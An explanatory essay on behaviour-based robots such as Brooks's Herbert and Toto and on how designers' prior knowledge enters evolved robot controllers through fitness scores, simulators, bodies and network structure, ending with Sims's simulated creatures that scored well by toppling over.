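Allen, Brooks's first robot, had two lower layers that kept it clear of obstacles and made it wander. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* describes a third layer, which used the sonars to look for distant places and steered towards them. Its heading replaced the random one used for wandering but was still combined with the push away from obstacles, so Allen rarely drove exactly where the third layer pointed it. The third layer therefore tracked the robot's actual movement from its wheels and sent down new headings to correct the difference, without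 needing any information about the obstacles.

The builders decided that obstacles should repel the robot and distant places should attract it. The path that resulted depended on the layout of the room. In a straight corridor, for instance, the nearer wall repels the robot more strongly, so the sideways pushes should cancel only in the middle.

Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, showed how little computing layered behaviours can need. Their whole three-layer program fitted on one chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drew a car towards moving objects and another stopped it when something was too close, so the car chased things but kept a short distance from them.

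### Herbert and the drinks cans

Herbert had the much harder job of wandering around offices, taking empty drinks cans from people's desks and carrying them home. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes its controller, which had more than 40 independent behaviours running on 24 small processors.

The behaviours did not call one another or even exchange messages. Each read some sensors and sent commands to a network that settled conflicts before they reached the motors. The behaviours coordinated through their effects on the robot and the room:

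1. A laser range-finder measured the shapes in front of the robot, up to about 3.7 metres away. If one looked like a can, the robot drove until its arm was lined up with it.
2. No message told the arm's behaviours about the can. They monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped.
3. Sensors on the hand located the can, and the arm moved until the two fingers were on either side of it.
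4. The can interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers, which triggered a reflex that closed the hand.
5. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

If a person handed Herbert a can, the robot would grip it and retract its arm, even though it had not searched for the can. Brooks saw this as a major advantage. The controller did not rely on predictions of what should happen next, so the robot could benefit from good luck and respond when circumstances changed.

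But a cue can be ambiguous. The wheels would also stop if a chair blocked the robot, and the arm would then search for a can that wasn't there. In a 1991 critique that Gat quotes, Hartley reported trying to let behaviours communicate through the world and seldom finding it useful, because "very similar states of the world could mean different things depending on the context".

Herbert's parts seem to have worked better than the whole. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks reported that the arm could reliably find and pick up a can, even among clutter, when the robot was parked in front of one. But Gat called Herbert "very unreliable" and wrote that there was no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Both can be true because small failure rates compound over several steps. If a retrieval took eight steps and each worked nine times out of ten, all eight would succeed in only 0.9^8,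 or about 43 per cent, of attempts. Herbert could improve those odds by repeating some steps, but there is still some reason to doubt popular accounts of it gathering cans night after night.

### Toto's map

Maja Matarić, a student in Brooks's group, used the robot Toto to test whether a machine built from layered behaviours could have a map, even though its architecture had no central memory to store one in.

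Toto's lower behaviours avoided collisions and followed walls. Others used its 12 sonars and a compass to recognise walls, corridors and clutter as landmarks. Toto also had a pool of identical, unused behaviours. When the robot came to a new landmark, one of these came to represent it and formed links to the behaviours for adjacent landmarks. These linked behaviours were the map, and the ones that matched the robot's current location became more active.

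To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button on the robot. The behaviour for the destination then sent a signal to its neighbours, which passed it on. Suppose landmarks A, B, C and D lie in a row, and Toto is at A and has to reach D. The signal spreads from D through C and B to A, so Toto heads for B, the neighbour from which the signal arrived. At B it heads for C, and then for D, without any part of the controller containing the whole route.

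Matarić later added expectations about which landmark should come next, so Toto could work out where it was after getting lost. She then added a rough estimate of position, which made similar landmarks easier to tell apart. Neither addition changed the existing network. But the architecture could not create new units while running, so the number of units in the pool limited how many places Toto could remember.

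| Robot | What the builders supplied | What arose in the room | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | Pushes from obstacles, attraction to distant places | The path around people and furniture | Demonstrations, but no figures |
| Herbert | Every step of a retrieval and the cue that starts it | When each step happened, and whether some were skipped | Arm reliable when parked, full task unreliable |
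| Toto | Landmark types, a pool of behaviours, rules for linking them | The map of a particular place and the routes through it | Better performance after each addition, but Brooks gave no figures |

Toto is the strongest example of a result its builders did not specify, because the same controller would build a different map in a different building. Herbert's success depended more on its builders foreseeing each step.

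### When behaviours get in each other's way

Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture to build mobile robots that could operate on their own for long periods. Such a robot needs many behaviours, which can interfere with each other. Twelve behaviours form 66 pairs, and 40 form 780. Most pairs never conflict, but the builder has to foresee which ones will.

To reach a can, Herbert has to drive up to a desk, but its obstacle avoidance would normally keep it away. If the builder weakens the avoidance near desks, the robot may also get too close to a person sitting at one.

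Hartley found that subsumption was not modular enough. A higher layer changes signals inside a lower one, so even a small change to the lower layer, or to the vehicle, could force a redesign of the whole controller. Ranking one behaviour "higher" than another was sometimes artificial, and sometimes the lower one should have taken priority.

Brooks reported that debugging had not been very difficult, because one can see at a glance how a robot is interacting with the world. This is plausible for a machine like Genghis, whose controller consists mostly of six copies of the same eight units. But in a robot with 40 different behaviours, it is much easier to see that the arm has missed the can than to find out which behaviour caused the miss.

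In 1990 Brooks listed how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours productively as an unsolved problem. His newer Behavior Language grouped units into behaviours that could not access one another's internal workings, which looks like a response to the same difficulty. Gat wrote in 1998 that no robot built with subsumption alone had since matched Herbert's abilities. Gat was not neutral, because he had developed a rival architecture, but Brooks's list supports the view that subsumption was hard to scale.

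### Kirsh's objection

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh thought that the approach lacked something more basic than better ways to combine behaviours. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), he challenged the idea that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. The article appeared in the same journal volume as Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation*, but Kirsh had submitted it in 1987, before Toto existed.

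Kirsh argued that having a concept includes being able to recognise a property that several things share and to consider that other things might have it too. Someone with the concept "red" can think of an apple as red and imagine a green door painted red. Brooks usually wrote about representations in general, but Kirsh thought concepts were the real issue, since Brooks's robots were already full of signals that corresponded to things in the world.

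Kirsh conceded a lot to Brooks. A person can do a jigsaw puzzle largely by looking for edges that fit, because a correctly placed piece stays correct and never blocks a later one. Kirsh called such behaviour "situation-determined" and thought walking and avoiding collisions were similar. This kind of behaviour works if the necessary cues are in view and mistakes can be undone.

Many everyday tasks do not meet these conditions. Someone making tea for guests has to know how many are coming before putting out cups, and nothing in the kitchen shows that number. People may also have to predict what others will do, prepare for something out of sight, or follow advice. If you hear that a friend has broken a leg, you expect crutches and can recognise the friend from farther away.

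Kirsh also doubted that finely tuned behaviours would transfer to new objects. Learning to recognise a cola can by a red streak and a shiny round surface does not help a robot deal with coffee cups. Its builder could store a table with a separate grip for every kind of object, but the right grip also depends on weight, hardness and texture. With 20 shapes and five levels of each property, the table would need 20 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 2,500 entries. A robot that could estimate these properties and work out a grip would not need the table. Kirsh noted that this would require internal representations, though not necessarily concepts.

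### What Brooks answered

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks answered critics who said his approach could never do some particular thing, though he did not mention Kirsh. He wrote that nobody complains that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, and that it is just as unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He admitted that researchers like him claimed to be on the way to solving the whole problem, and he asked for as much time to work on it as other researchers had been given.

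That is a good defence of the research but not of the 97 per cent figure. The designers of a medical program never claimed that it used the same principles as mountain climbing, so its limits don't count against them. Brooks did make the broader claim, so what his robots could not do was relevant.

Brooks's argument that a complete model of the world is impossible to obtain and unnecessary has held up well as a warning against waiting for perfect perception. But a robot without a complete model may still need a partial one. Toto, for example, needed some record of where it had been to return to a chosen landmark. By 1991 Brooks was writing that the new robots used representations, plans and goals, and he objected only to the central, symbolic kind.

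Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model has an obvious exception, which Gat illustrates with sonar. A smooth wall can reflect the sound away from the robot, so the wall disappears from the readings. A robot that relies only on its current readings may hit the wall, but one that remembers the wall from a moment ago can slow down.

### Joining reactions to plans

Several groups kept the fast reactions and added memory and planning. Gat describes an early step towards this, a small robot called Tooth, completed in 1989. Tooth looked for foam coffee cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Its higher layers sent advice to the lower ones instead of replacing their signals. Gat reports that Tooth and a later outdoor robot with the same kind of controller ran "many dozens of trials without failing". He acknowledges that their tasks were easier than Herbert's. Changing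 the task also meant rewriting the program.

Around 1990, three groups arrived at similar solutions to that last problem. One of them was led by Connell, who had programmed Herbert. Gat's own version was called ATLANTIS, and its three parts run at the same time:

- The controller connects sensors directly to motors and runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall. It keeps almost no memory.
- The sequencer decides which behaviour should run now, using memory of what has already happened. If one fails, the sequencer can try another.
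- The deliberator does slow work such as planning a route, which involves predicting the future. The robot can change behaviours several times before the deliberator finishes.

In a can-collecting robot of this type, the controller might follow a corridor while the deliberator works out which office to visit next. If a closed door stops the robot, the sequencer can send it to another office without waiting for a new plan. This requires behaviours that detect their own failures. Gat thought programmers could write such behaviours for real robots, but not behaviours that never fail.

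By 1998 Gat considered the three-layer design the de facto standard. Its success supports both Brooks's argument for short paths from sensors to motors and Kirsh's argument that memory and planning are needed. The design also requires designers to specify more. Herbert's steps were ordered by a series of physical cues, whereas in a three-layer robot a programmer writes much of the order into the sequencer, where other people can read and change it.

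Kirsh's stronger claim, that flexible action needs concepts, is harder to settle. *Beyond Tasks* (Menik and Jayalath, 2026) describes recent robot-learning systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which learn to turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. These systems can follow instructions and carry skills over to new tasks, which Kirsh thought Brooks's robots would struggle to do. The designers of the newer systems did not write the concepts in by hand. Kirsh had allowed that a system could in principle have the abilities that come with concepts without passing symbols around inside it. On this point the evidence now supports Kirsh's view of what robots need more than Brooks's, but it does not support the older assumption that programmers have to supply concepts as statements in logic.

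### Vacuum cleaners and humanoids

Brooks also took his approach into business, founding iRobot in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, whose thesis had been on Genghis. In 2002 iRobot began selling the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. The early models had no map of the home and covered the floor with a few simple behaviours, such as driving in spirals, following walls and turning away from obstacles. Vacuuming meets Kirsh's conditions unusually well, because the robot can clean a missed patch later and rarely makes a mistake it cannot undo. iRobot later added mapping, which lets a robot clean in rows and go to a particular room.

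In the 1990s Brooks turned to Cog, a humanoid robot intended to show abilities that children develop in their first couple of years. Rutkowska (1995), in *Can Development Be Designed?*, notes that the plans called for far more layers than any earlier robot had. The planned layers ranged from following things by eye and locating sounds to an early form of language. Cog was too early in its development for Rutkowska to judge its performance, and Gat found no published results three years later.

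Rutkowska's main concern was how Cog's designers chose its layers. Their list amounted to a theory of child development, although they did not intend the robot as a model of it. For reaching, the list included holding the hands together but left out a stage in which infants raise an arm towards an object without touching it. Nobody knew which of the two mattered more for learning to reach.

Copying a behaviour from infants is also difficult because the same result can have different causes. Rutkowska describes infants watching an object pass behind a screen. At three months, some are looking at the far side when the object reappears, but only because their eyes kept moving. At nine months, they typically stop when the object disappears, then look straight across to where it will come out. A designer who counted only correct anticipations might add a "search for hidden objects" layer that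 three-month-olds do not have.

In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because videos do not record touch. He also pointed out that earlier successes of machine learning, such as speech recognition, depended on people finding good ways to prepare the data. This continues his 1990 insistence on grounding robots in physical sensing, but the dispute has moved from whether a robot should have internal models to what it should learn from.

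### A proposal for an animal-like layer

In September 2026, Menik and Jayalath proposed using modern robot learning to recreate something close to Brooks's early repertoire. Their "ethological behavioral substrate" is a layer that would run all the time, between basic skills such as balance and higher ones such as using tools. It would make a robot turn towards a sound, explore, avoid hazards, keep a suitable distance from people and break off an activity when something more urgent happened. They suggest robotic pets as a starting point, and sensor harnesses on real animals as one way to collect training data.

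Menik and Jayalath's central problem, which Brooks also faced, is how a robot should decide which of several competing behaviours takes over. Brooks's group set the priorities by hand. Menik and Jayalath want the robot to learn to choose, either within one large model or by combining separately trained parts. That would spare a designer from working through hundreds of pairs of behaviours, but people would still choose which animals to record and what counts as an appropriate response.

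Menik and Jayalath's paper is a proposal and presents no robot or experiment. It cites earlier robotic animals, such as Sony's dog AIBO, whose behaviour was largely engineered, and learning systems that have acquired many separate skills. These examples suggest a gap in current research but do not show that learning can fill it. The paper leaves open whether the extra layer would make a robot more robust or adaptable. Running the same robot on the same tasks with and without the layer could test this.

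## How does a designer's knowledge get into an evolved controller?

Brooks's group decided by hand how each new behaviour should interact with the older ones. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, at the University of Sussex, thought that people would soon be unable to do this for more capable robots. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics* (1992), they argued that the difficulty of designing a controller can grow with the number of possible interactions between its parts, which rises much faster than the number of parts. Forty behaviours, for example, can form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. They concluded that foreseeing which interactions matter takes either an impossibly large calculation or "a creative act on the part of the designer", which nobody can turn into a method.

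They proposed that a program should instead vary whole controllers and keep those that perform best. The program does not have to identify the important interactions, because testing the whole robot tests all of them together. It does need a fitness function, the score it uses to compare controllers, so people still have to specify what counts as a good result even when they cannot specify how the parts should interact.

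Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, judged that writing a suitable fitness score is much easier than writing the corresponding controller, but warned that no procedure turns a description of the desired behaviour into a score that will produce it. Most people write a score from experience, try it and adjust it.

### One generation, step by step

Nick Jakobi, also at Sussex, evolved a controller for an eight-legged robot about 30 centimetres long, with two motors per leg. Jakobi (1998), in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, described a fairly typical procedure:

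1. Encode: a list of 177 numbers, each from 0 to 99, describes one controller. Most of them set the strengths of connections in a neural network.
2. Test: the program builds a controller from each list and runs it on a simulated robot for 20 seconds.
3. Score: the fitness function turns the robot's movements into a single number.
4. Select: to make a new list, the program picks two pairs of controllers at random, and the higher scorer in each pair becomes a parent. A poor controller can therefore become a parent if its rival happens to be worse.
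5. Vary: the program joins the beginning of one parent's list to the end of the other's. Each number then has a 2 per cent chance of changing, so three or four of the 177 typically change.
6. Repeat: the new lists replace the old ones, except that the best controller survives unaltered.

Reliable controllers appeared within about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours on a workstation of the time. The same trials on a real robot would have taken more than 11 weeks, even without breaks for repairs.

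Prior knowledge, meaning what the designers already know or assume about the solution, can enter at several of these steps. The encoding determines which controllers are possible, the simulator determines which movements work, and the score determines which controllers have offspring. Researchers have studied the score most closely.

### Seven kinds of score

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys experiments in the field, mainly those with real robots. It sorts fitness functions, the scores used to select controllers, into seven classes by how much prior knowledge each contains. The researchers chose this measure because the less knowledge designers put in, the more of the behaviour must have come from evolution.

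| Class of score | What earns a high score | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Matching a set of known correct responses | Very high |
| Behavioural | Acting in ways the designer expects to be useful | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple ability at first, then harder ones that build on it | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A mixture of useful actions and full or partial success | Moderate |
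| Environmental incremental | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | Doing better than other robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Completing the task by any means | Very low |

A score based on training data helps little with a difficult task, because someone who knows the right response to every situation could write a conventional controller. Behavioural scores require less knowledge but still include the designer's assumptions about how to solve the task. For example, a designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles might reward it for turning when its front sensors detect something close. Nelson and colleagues point out that the robot then evolves to turn in response to its sensors, which is more specific than not hitting things.

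Even a score for partial success contains assumptions. If a robot has to reach a lamp, a designer might give more points to controllers that end up closer to it. This assumes that getting closer is progress, but in a building with many walls, the robot may have to move away from the lamp to reach the corridor that leads there.

Behavioural and tailored scores were by far the most common, but scores with more prior knowledge were not associated with more impressive results. The most complex behaviours in the survey combined three or four simpler ones, and in three of the four studies that achieved this, the scores contained relatively little prior knowledge. Four studies are too few to show that scores with less prior knowledge work better. According to the survey, most failed attempts probably went unpublished, so the literature is a poor guide to how often any class of score fails.

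Floreano and Urzelai preferred to place scores along three axes:

- Functional or behavioural: a functional score measures how the controller works, such as how fast its leg signals oscillate. A behavioural score measures the effects, such as the distance the robot covers.
- External or internal: an external score needs information that the robot cannot obtain itself, such as its exact position from an overhead camera. An internal score uses only the robot's own sensors.
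- Explicit or implicit: a score is more explicit the more conditions the designer imposes, which the number of terms in it roughly indicates.

The two papers use "behavioural" in different senses. For Floreano and Urzelai, distance covered is a behavioural score because it measures an effect. Nelson and colleagues use the term for scores that measure how the robot acts, whatever it achieves, so distance belongs at the opposite end of their ranking from behavioural scores.

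Floreano and Urzelai illustrated the axes with two scores for an imaginary walking robot. In both, d is the reading of a sensor under the belly, and it is higher when the robot stays off the floor:

f₁ = 2a + b × d

f₂ = c + d

In f₁, a measures how well the legs' oscillations match a chosen frequency, and b is the distance covered. In f₂, c is the current that goes to the motors. The researchers expected f₁ to produce efficient gaits of a particular kind, but perhaps only after a long search, because it imposes more conditions. A robot could measure everything in f₂ itself, but f₂ might produce a robot that keeps its legs moving and hardly goes anywhere.

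The external axis matters because people tend to measure what they would notice as onlookers. Floreano and colleagues evolved robots to chase others that could move faster, and scored them on how soon they caught their prey. When the researchers measured the best predators by their distance from the prey, all did very badly because they had not evolved to stay close. Another team had used distance as the score in similar experiments, which assumes that a good predator stays near its prey.

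### Three scores for the same walker

An invented example shows how much depends on the score. Suppose a program is evolving a controller for a six-legged robot, and four candidates have just finished a 20-second test. The designer is considering three scores:

- Leg pattern: the percentage of leg positions, up or down, that match the tripod gait.
- Partial progress: one point for each second that the belly stays off the floor, plus 10 points per metre forward.
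- Distance: the number of metres forward, however the robot covers them.

| What the robot does | Leg pattern | Partial progress | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times its steps perfectly but barely swings its legs | 100% | 20 + 1 = 21 | 0.1 |
| Stands still | 50% | 20 + 0 = 20 | 0 |
| Drags its belly along the floor | 55% | 0 + 15 = 15 | 1.5 |
| Walks unevenly and sags for the last two seconds | 60% | 18 + 12 = 30 | 1.2 |

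Each score ranks a different robot first. The leg-pattern score is highest for the robot that hardly moves, and the one that stands still gets half marks because the tripod gait always has three legs on the ground. This score fixes the gait in advance, but not how far the legs swing or even whether the robot goes forwards or backwards.

The partial-progress score doesn't specify a gait, but it includes the idea that a walking robot should hold its body up. It also depends on how the designer weighs posture against distance. Suppose a robot earns 20 points for standing still. At 10 points per metre, a robot that drags its belly for 1.5 metres earns only 15 points, but at 20 points per metre it earns 30 and outscores the standing robot.

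A score based only on distance doesn't specify the robot's posture, its gait or even how many legs it uses. Nelson and colleagues would call this an aggregate score, since covering ground is the task itself. The designer still chooses the direction, the time limit and the floor surface, and a different gait might score best over two minutes or on gravel.

### When every candidate scores zero

The designer could be stricter still and give one point to any robot that crosses a line two metres away and none to the rest. All four candidates would then score zero, and the program would have to choose parents at random, even though one robot had covered three-quarters of the distance.

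Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. A score can guide the search only if some candidates score higher than others, but a first generation of random controllers may contain none that can do the task at all. If one random controller in 10,000 could cross the line, a first generation of 100 would include one only about 1 per cent of the time. The problem is worse for tasks with several steps, such as finding an object, picking it up and carrying it home.

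Designers usually remedy this with prior knowledge. They can reward partial success, begin with a simpler ability, or move the line closer. Nelson and colleagues suggest using a tailored score until the robots can do the task badly, then scoring only success and having the robots compete. The competition gets harder as the robots improve, without anyone specifying how they should improve.

Floreano and Urzelai warn that extra conditions can also make the problem worse. If a designer multiplies distance by the share of time that the belly is off the floor, a first generation that can move only by dragging itself will score zero, whereas distance alone would have separated the better crawlers from the worse. Adding terms usually gives a robot partial credit for each, while multiplying them can require it to satisfy all of them at once.

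Walking on a flat floor is a fairly forgiving task for evolution because many random leg movements shift the body at least slightly. Scoring controllers by distance should therefore usually produce some differences to select on.

### Evolving the parts or the whole

One of the first evolved walking robots relied heavily on partial goals. In 1992, Lewis, Fagg and Solidum evolved a neural network for a real six-legged robot called Rodney. They worked in stages, which Reeve (1999) summarises in *Generating walking behaviours in legged robots*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh. They first evolved a two-neuron oscillator and put a copy on each joint. Then they evolved the connections between the joints of a leg until the leg moved correctly, and finally the connections between the legs. The robot learned to walk with insect-like gaits.

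The score for the oscillator measured the frequency and size of its oscillations, so the designers had to know what rhythm a walking leg needs before the robot had taken a step. They had also decided that walking requires joints that move rhythmically, legs made up of those joints, and coordination between the legs. This closely resembles Brooks's method, in that people still choose the stages, but a program adjusts the connections at each one.

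Randall Beer's earlier controller had copied the cockroach. He and John Gallagher instead evolved a network for a simulated insect and scored its overall performance, without separate targets for oscillators or single legs. Their group later evolved a controller in simulation and ran it on a real six-legged robot. According to Reeve, the transfer caused no problems.

Gallagher and Beer still influenced the result through the feedback they gave the controllers. Some controllers relied on signals from the legs to trigger each movement and stopped walking if the signals were interrupted. Others evolved without feedback and produced a crude rhythm that could not adapt. A third group generated its own rhythm and adjusted it to the legs.

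These experiments differ in their robots, networks and tests, so they cannot show whether staging makes the search easier. Rodney's designers also had good reason to want a short search, because they tested every controller on the real robot.

Reeve objected that staging requires "detailed knowledge of exactly how a joint or a leg should move", which designers may not have for a new robot. The thesis therefore tried to manage without it, using a simulated four-legged robot that could fall over. The basic score was average speed over five seconds. Reeve then evolved controllers with extra terms in the score and compared the best ones by their speed over 20 seconds:

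- A penalty for letting the body sink made no clear difference on its own.
- Reducing the weight of the first few seconds, when the robot is still getting into its stride, seemed to help a little.
- Adding a penalty for the body touching the ground as well produced a clear and statistically significant improvement.
- Further terms that rewarded active or oscillating neurons and joints brought no significant gain.

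The helpful terms described what the whole robot should avoid or when its performance mattered, while the unhelpful ones described what should happen inside the controller. Reeve concluded that designers do not know enough about a good controller's inner workings to reward them directly.

*Beyond black-box optimization* (Doncieux and Mouret, 2014) separates "goal refiners", which change what counts as a good solution, from "process helpers", which make a good solution easier to find. The penalty for touching the ground looks like a goal refiner, because it adds a requirement. It must also have helped the search, because it made the finished controllers faster, and Reeve judged them on speed alone.

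Reeve's results support the thesis's suggestion that staged evolution may be unnecessary, at least for four-legged robots like these. But Reeve never ran a staged and an unstaged search on the same robot, so the results do not show that staging is useless. The unstaged method also failed on a two-legged robot, which at best hopped a few times and then fell over. Reeve suspected that the robot's body was partly responsible, but intermediate goals might also be most useful for harder balancing tasks like this one.

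Divband Soorati and Hamann (2015), in *The Effect of Fitness Function Design on Performance in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested the effect of prior knowledge more directly. They used each of four fitness function classes from Nelson and colleagues to evolve controllers for the same simulated tasks, which included avoiding obstacles and returning to a goal, but not walking. They confirmed that putting more prior knowledge into the score can make a task easier.

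That is consistent with Reeve's findings, since the ground-contact penalty helped and the oscillation terms did not. Prior knowledge can help if it is right, but adding more of it does not guarantee better results. Building knowledge into the score also makes published results hard to compare. If one team's robot learns a task in 50 generations and another's in 500, the difference may come from how much of the solution the first team wrote into its score.

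### A simulator that favours lifted legs

Jakobi's eight-legged robot shows how a designer can put knowledge about walking into the simulator. Such a robot is hard to simulate accurately because its legs can collide, slip or push against each other. In 1992 Harvey and colleagues had recommended keeping simulations as close to reality as possible, with careful measurements and plenty of random noise. Jakobi instead built what he called a minimal simulation, which has to be accurate only when the robot is walking well. If a controller makes the legs clash, the simulated result can be wrong, as long as the controller gets a low score.

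The simulator calculated the speed of each side of the robot from its four legs. It multiplied each leg's movement by a number between 0 and 1 that was larger the closer the leg was to the ground. Suppose two legs on one side push the body forward by 0.1 while the other two swing the opposite way by 0.1, ready for their next push. If all four are equally low, with a factor of 0.8, they cancel out:

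0.08 + 0.08 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0

If the two swinging legs are higher and have a factor of only 0.2, the side moves forward:

0.08 + 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.02 = 0.12

The physics is wrong, because a leg in the air cannot push the robot. But it gives the search a smooth path towards walking, since lifting a swinging leg slightly higher earns a slightly better score. On a real floor, a small lift might change nothing until the foot left the ground. Jakobi recommended shaping the unrealistic parts of a simulation in this way to make evolution easier. In effect, the simulator eased the bootstrap problem without adding another term to the score.

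The robot was scored on four tasks, each lasting five seconds. It had to walk forwards when its sensors detected nothing, turn away from an object on its left or right, and back up after touching something in front. It lost points for being unstable or dragging its belly. The score included no term for the order of the steps, yet the controller that Jakobi described in detail used an eight-legged version of the tripod gait, with every leg exactly out of step with the one opposite.

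The network's fixed form probably contributed to this result. Each leg had the same small network of six neurons, so the program had to find 36 connection strengths for the legs instead of 8 × 36 = 288. The connections across the body were also identical to one another, as were those along it. Jakobi based this design on Beer and Gallagher's. It contains the assumption that every leg should work the same way and coordinate with its neighbours, which is sensible for walking but would be a handicap if the front legs had to do a different job.

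Because of a programming error, the program for a time applied the penalty for instability more or less at random, yet still evolved controllers that worked on the real robot. The penalty was therefore not essential, perhaps because the simulator and the network already favoured stable gaits. Jakobi did not investigate which of them compensated for the faulty penalty.

Jakobi reported that the evolved controllers made the real robot walk, turn and back away as intended. The robot had no sensors to record its leg positions, so he published no measurements of its steps. He also acknowledged that his method suits only some tasks. The designer has to know roughly what successful behaviour will look like to decide which parts of the simulated physics can be wrong.

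### Bodies, sensors and building blocks

The choice of body can matter as much as the choice of score. Many of Reeve's simulated robots moved fastest on their knees, and penalising this made them use their feet but slowed them down considerably. A version whose knees all bent the same way learned a fast trot on its feet without any penalty. The direction of the knees had made the trot much easier to find, but a designer who looked only at the scores might credit the program with discovering it.

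Designers also choose the building blocks that the evolutionary search combines into controllers. In 1991 Brooks proposed evolving programs in a high-level language that a compiler would translate into his Behavior Language. Harvey and colleagues objected that "the human designer's prejudices" enter through such ready-made units. They also expected high-level units to make the search harder, because a small change to a program can completely alter the robot's behaviour. Changing a connection in a neural network often has a milder effect, so the search is more likely to find a slightly better controller close to the current one.

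Designers also build assumptions into neural networks, and these can be wrong. In animals' spinal cords, neurons form groups that mostly control nearby muscles, so Reeve expected similar local connections to help a robot. Robots evolved with local connections did significantly worse than those with a network in which every neuron could influence every joint. Reeve suggested that animals may have local connections simply because their muscles are far apart, whereas distance does not limit simulated neurons. When a robot's four legs matched, however, it did much better with one controller shared by all of them than with separate controllers for the front and back pairs.

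The choice of sensors limits what a controller can respond to. Jakobi's robot had ten light sensors, but the evolved network received signals only from the infrared sensors, bumpers and whiskers, so it could not have evolved to seek a lamp. The choice of starting position also affects the controller. Floreano and Urzelai warn that if a robot always starts from the same place, its score may rise quickly, but the controller may fail from anywhere else. The score would not show this weakness, because the program never tested the robot from other positions.

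Nelson and colleagues listed sensors, motors, surroundings and starting conditions as other sources of prior knowledge, but they ranked experiments only by the knowledge in their scoring rules. An experiment can therefore rank low even if its designers supplied a lot of knowledge in other ways. For example, it could reward only distance but start with a body, a network and a simulator that make one gait almost inevitable.

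### Walkers and bodies evolved in 2026

In *Decentralized Evolution of Hexapod Gaits with Independent Leg Controllers*, Parker, Asaro and O'Connor (2026) combined a very simple score with a good deal of structure. They evolved gaits for a simulated version of Mantis, a very large six-legged robot with a diesel engine, and scored each gait by the farthest distance the robot reached along one axis in 20 seconds.

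Each leg had its own population of 50 candidates. In every generation, the program assembled 50 robots by taking one candidate for each leg. It tested each robot and gave all six of its legs the same score, so a good leg could get a low score because of poor partners. The candidates for different legs never exchanged information, but the shared score still favoured legs that worked well together.

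The team compared this with a method that tests each candidate alongside the best partners from the previous generation. With the same number of simulated trials, independent evolution produced robots that went farther on average over ten runs. It also did better when one leg was disabled throughout evolution. This shows that the program can find a gait for five working legs, but it does not show whether a finished controller could cope with losing a leg.

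The designers also fixed the form of every movement. Each leg has three joints, and the angle of a joint at time t is

θ(t) = A sin(2πft + φ) + O

The program chose how far each joint swings (A), when it swings (φ), and the angle it swings around (O). That makes nine numbers per leg, or 54 for the robot. The designers set the frequency f, which was the same for every joint, and limits on the joints' angles and speeds.

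Much of the coordination comes from giving every leg the same frequency. If one leg moved at 1 cycle per second and another at 1.05, they would be half a cycle out of step after ten seconds, and a good gait would turn into a bad one halfway through the test. With a shared frequency, any timing that works at the start continues to work. The formula also has no input from sensors, so the finished robot follows a fixed timetable, much like the one in Genghis's walk machine. The search was decentralised and nobody chose the order of the steps, but the legs do not respond to each other as they do in a controller based on Cruse's rules. Parker and colleagues have not yet tested the gaits on a physical robot.

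Other researchers let a program evolve the body as well. The designers no longer choose the body, but they must now decide how it gets a controller, because a new body is useless without one. In many such experiments, each body learns to move by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, for a fixed period before the program scores it. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* that the length of this period affects which bodies survive.

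They described a body's performance after C rounds of learning as roughly

A × tanh(αC / C\*)

Here A is the best performance the body can reach, α is how quickly it learns, and C\* is the number of rounds needed for learning to finish. The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and then levels off towards 1. Suppose C\* is 3,000. One body has A = 6 and α = 4, and another has A = 10 and α = 1.2. After 1,000 rounds, the fast learner leads by 5.2 to 3.8, but after 3,000 the slow learner leads by 8.3 to 6.0. A program that stops at 1,000 rounds, a common setting, would discard the better body.

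In one experiment by Song and colleagues, the speed of learning and the best possible performance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. Short training periods therefore favoured fast learners, which were no better in the long run, and also reduced the variety of bodies. Song and colleagues think this explains a well-known 2021 finding that evolution tends to produce bodies that learn faster. The learning curves in the 2021 study were still rising when training stopped, which supports this explanation, but Song and colleagues' own evidence comes from soft-bodied robots.

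Their remedy is a program that starts with a short training period and keeps extending it while fast learners are over-represented among the survivors. It matched the results of full training with up to 80 per cent less computation. The designers no longer had to guess the right training period, but they still chose nearly everything else. They decided that bodies would consist of square cells on a grid, with each cell empty, rigid, soft, or one of two kinds that expand and contract. They also chose the simulated physics and the three tasks. Two tasks involved moving a box, and the third was crossing a soft bridge.

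## What do evolved solutions reveal about the people who set up the search?

An evolutionary search keeps whatever scores well, including solutions its designers never considered. Such solutions often conflict with the designers' assumptions and can reveal what those assumptions were. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of surprising results, told by the researchers who obtained them.

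### Creatures that fell over

In 1994 Karl Sims described simulated creatures whose bodies and controllers had evolved together. He hoped they would move with limbs or snake-like motions, and scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The early runs instead produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some also somersaulted, which took them farther.

Suppose a creature is a pole 10 metres tall. If it topples, its midpoint lands 5 metres from where it started, which gives it an average speed of 0.5 metres per second over 10 seconds without taking a step. A taller pole would score even higher. Scoring creatures by average speed made sense only if they had to produce their own motion, but a tall body starts with energy that it releases by falling. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

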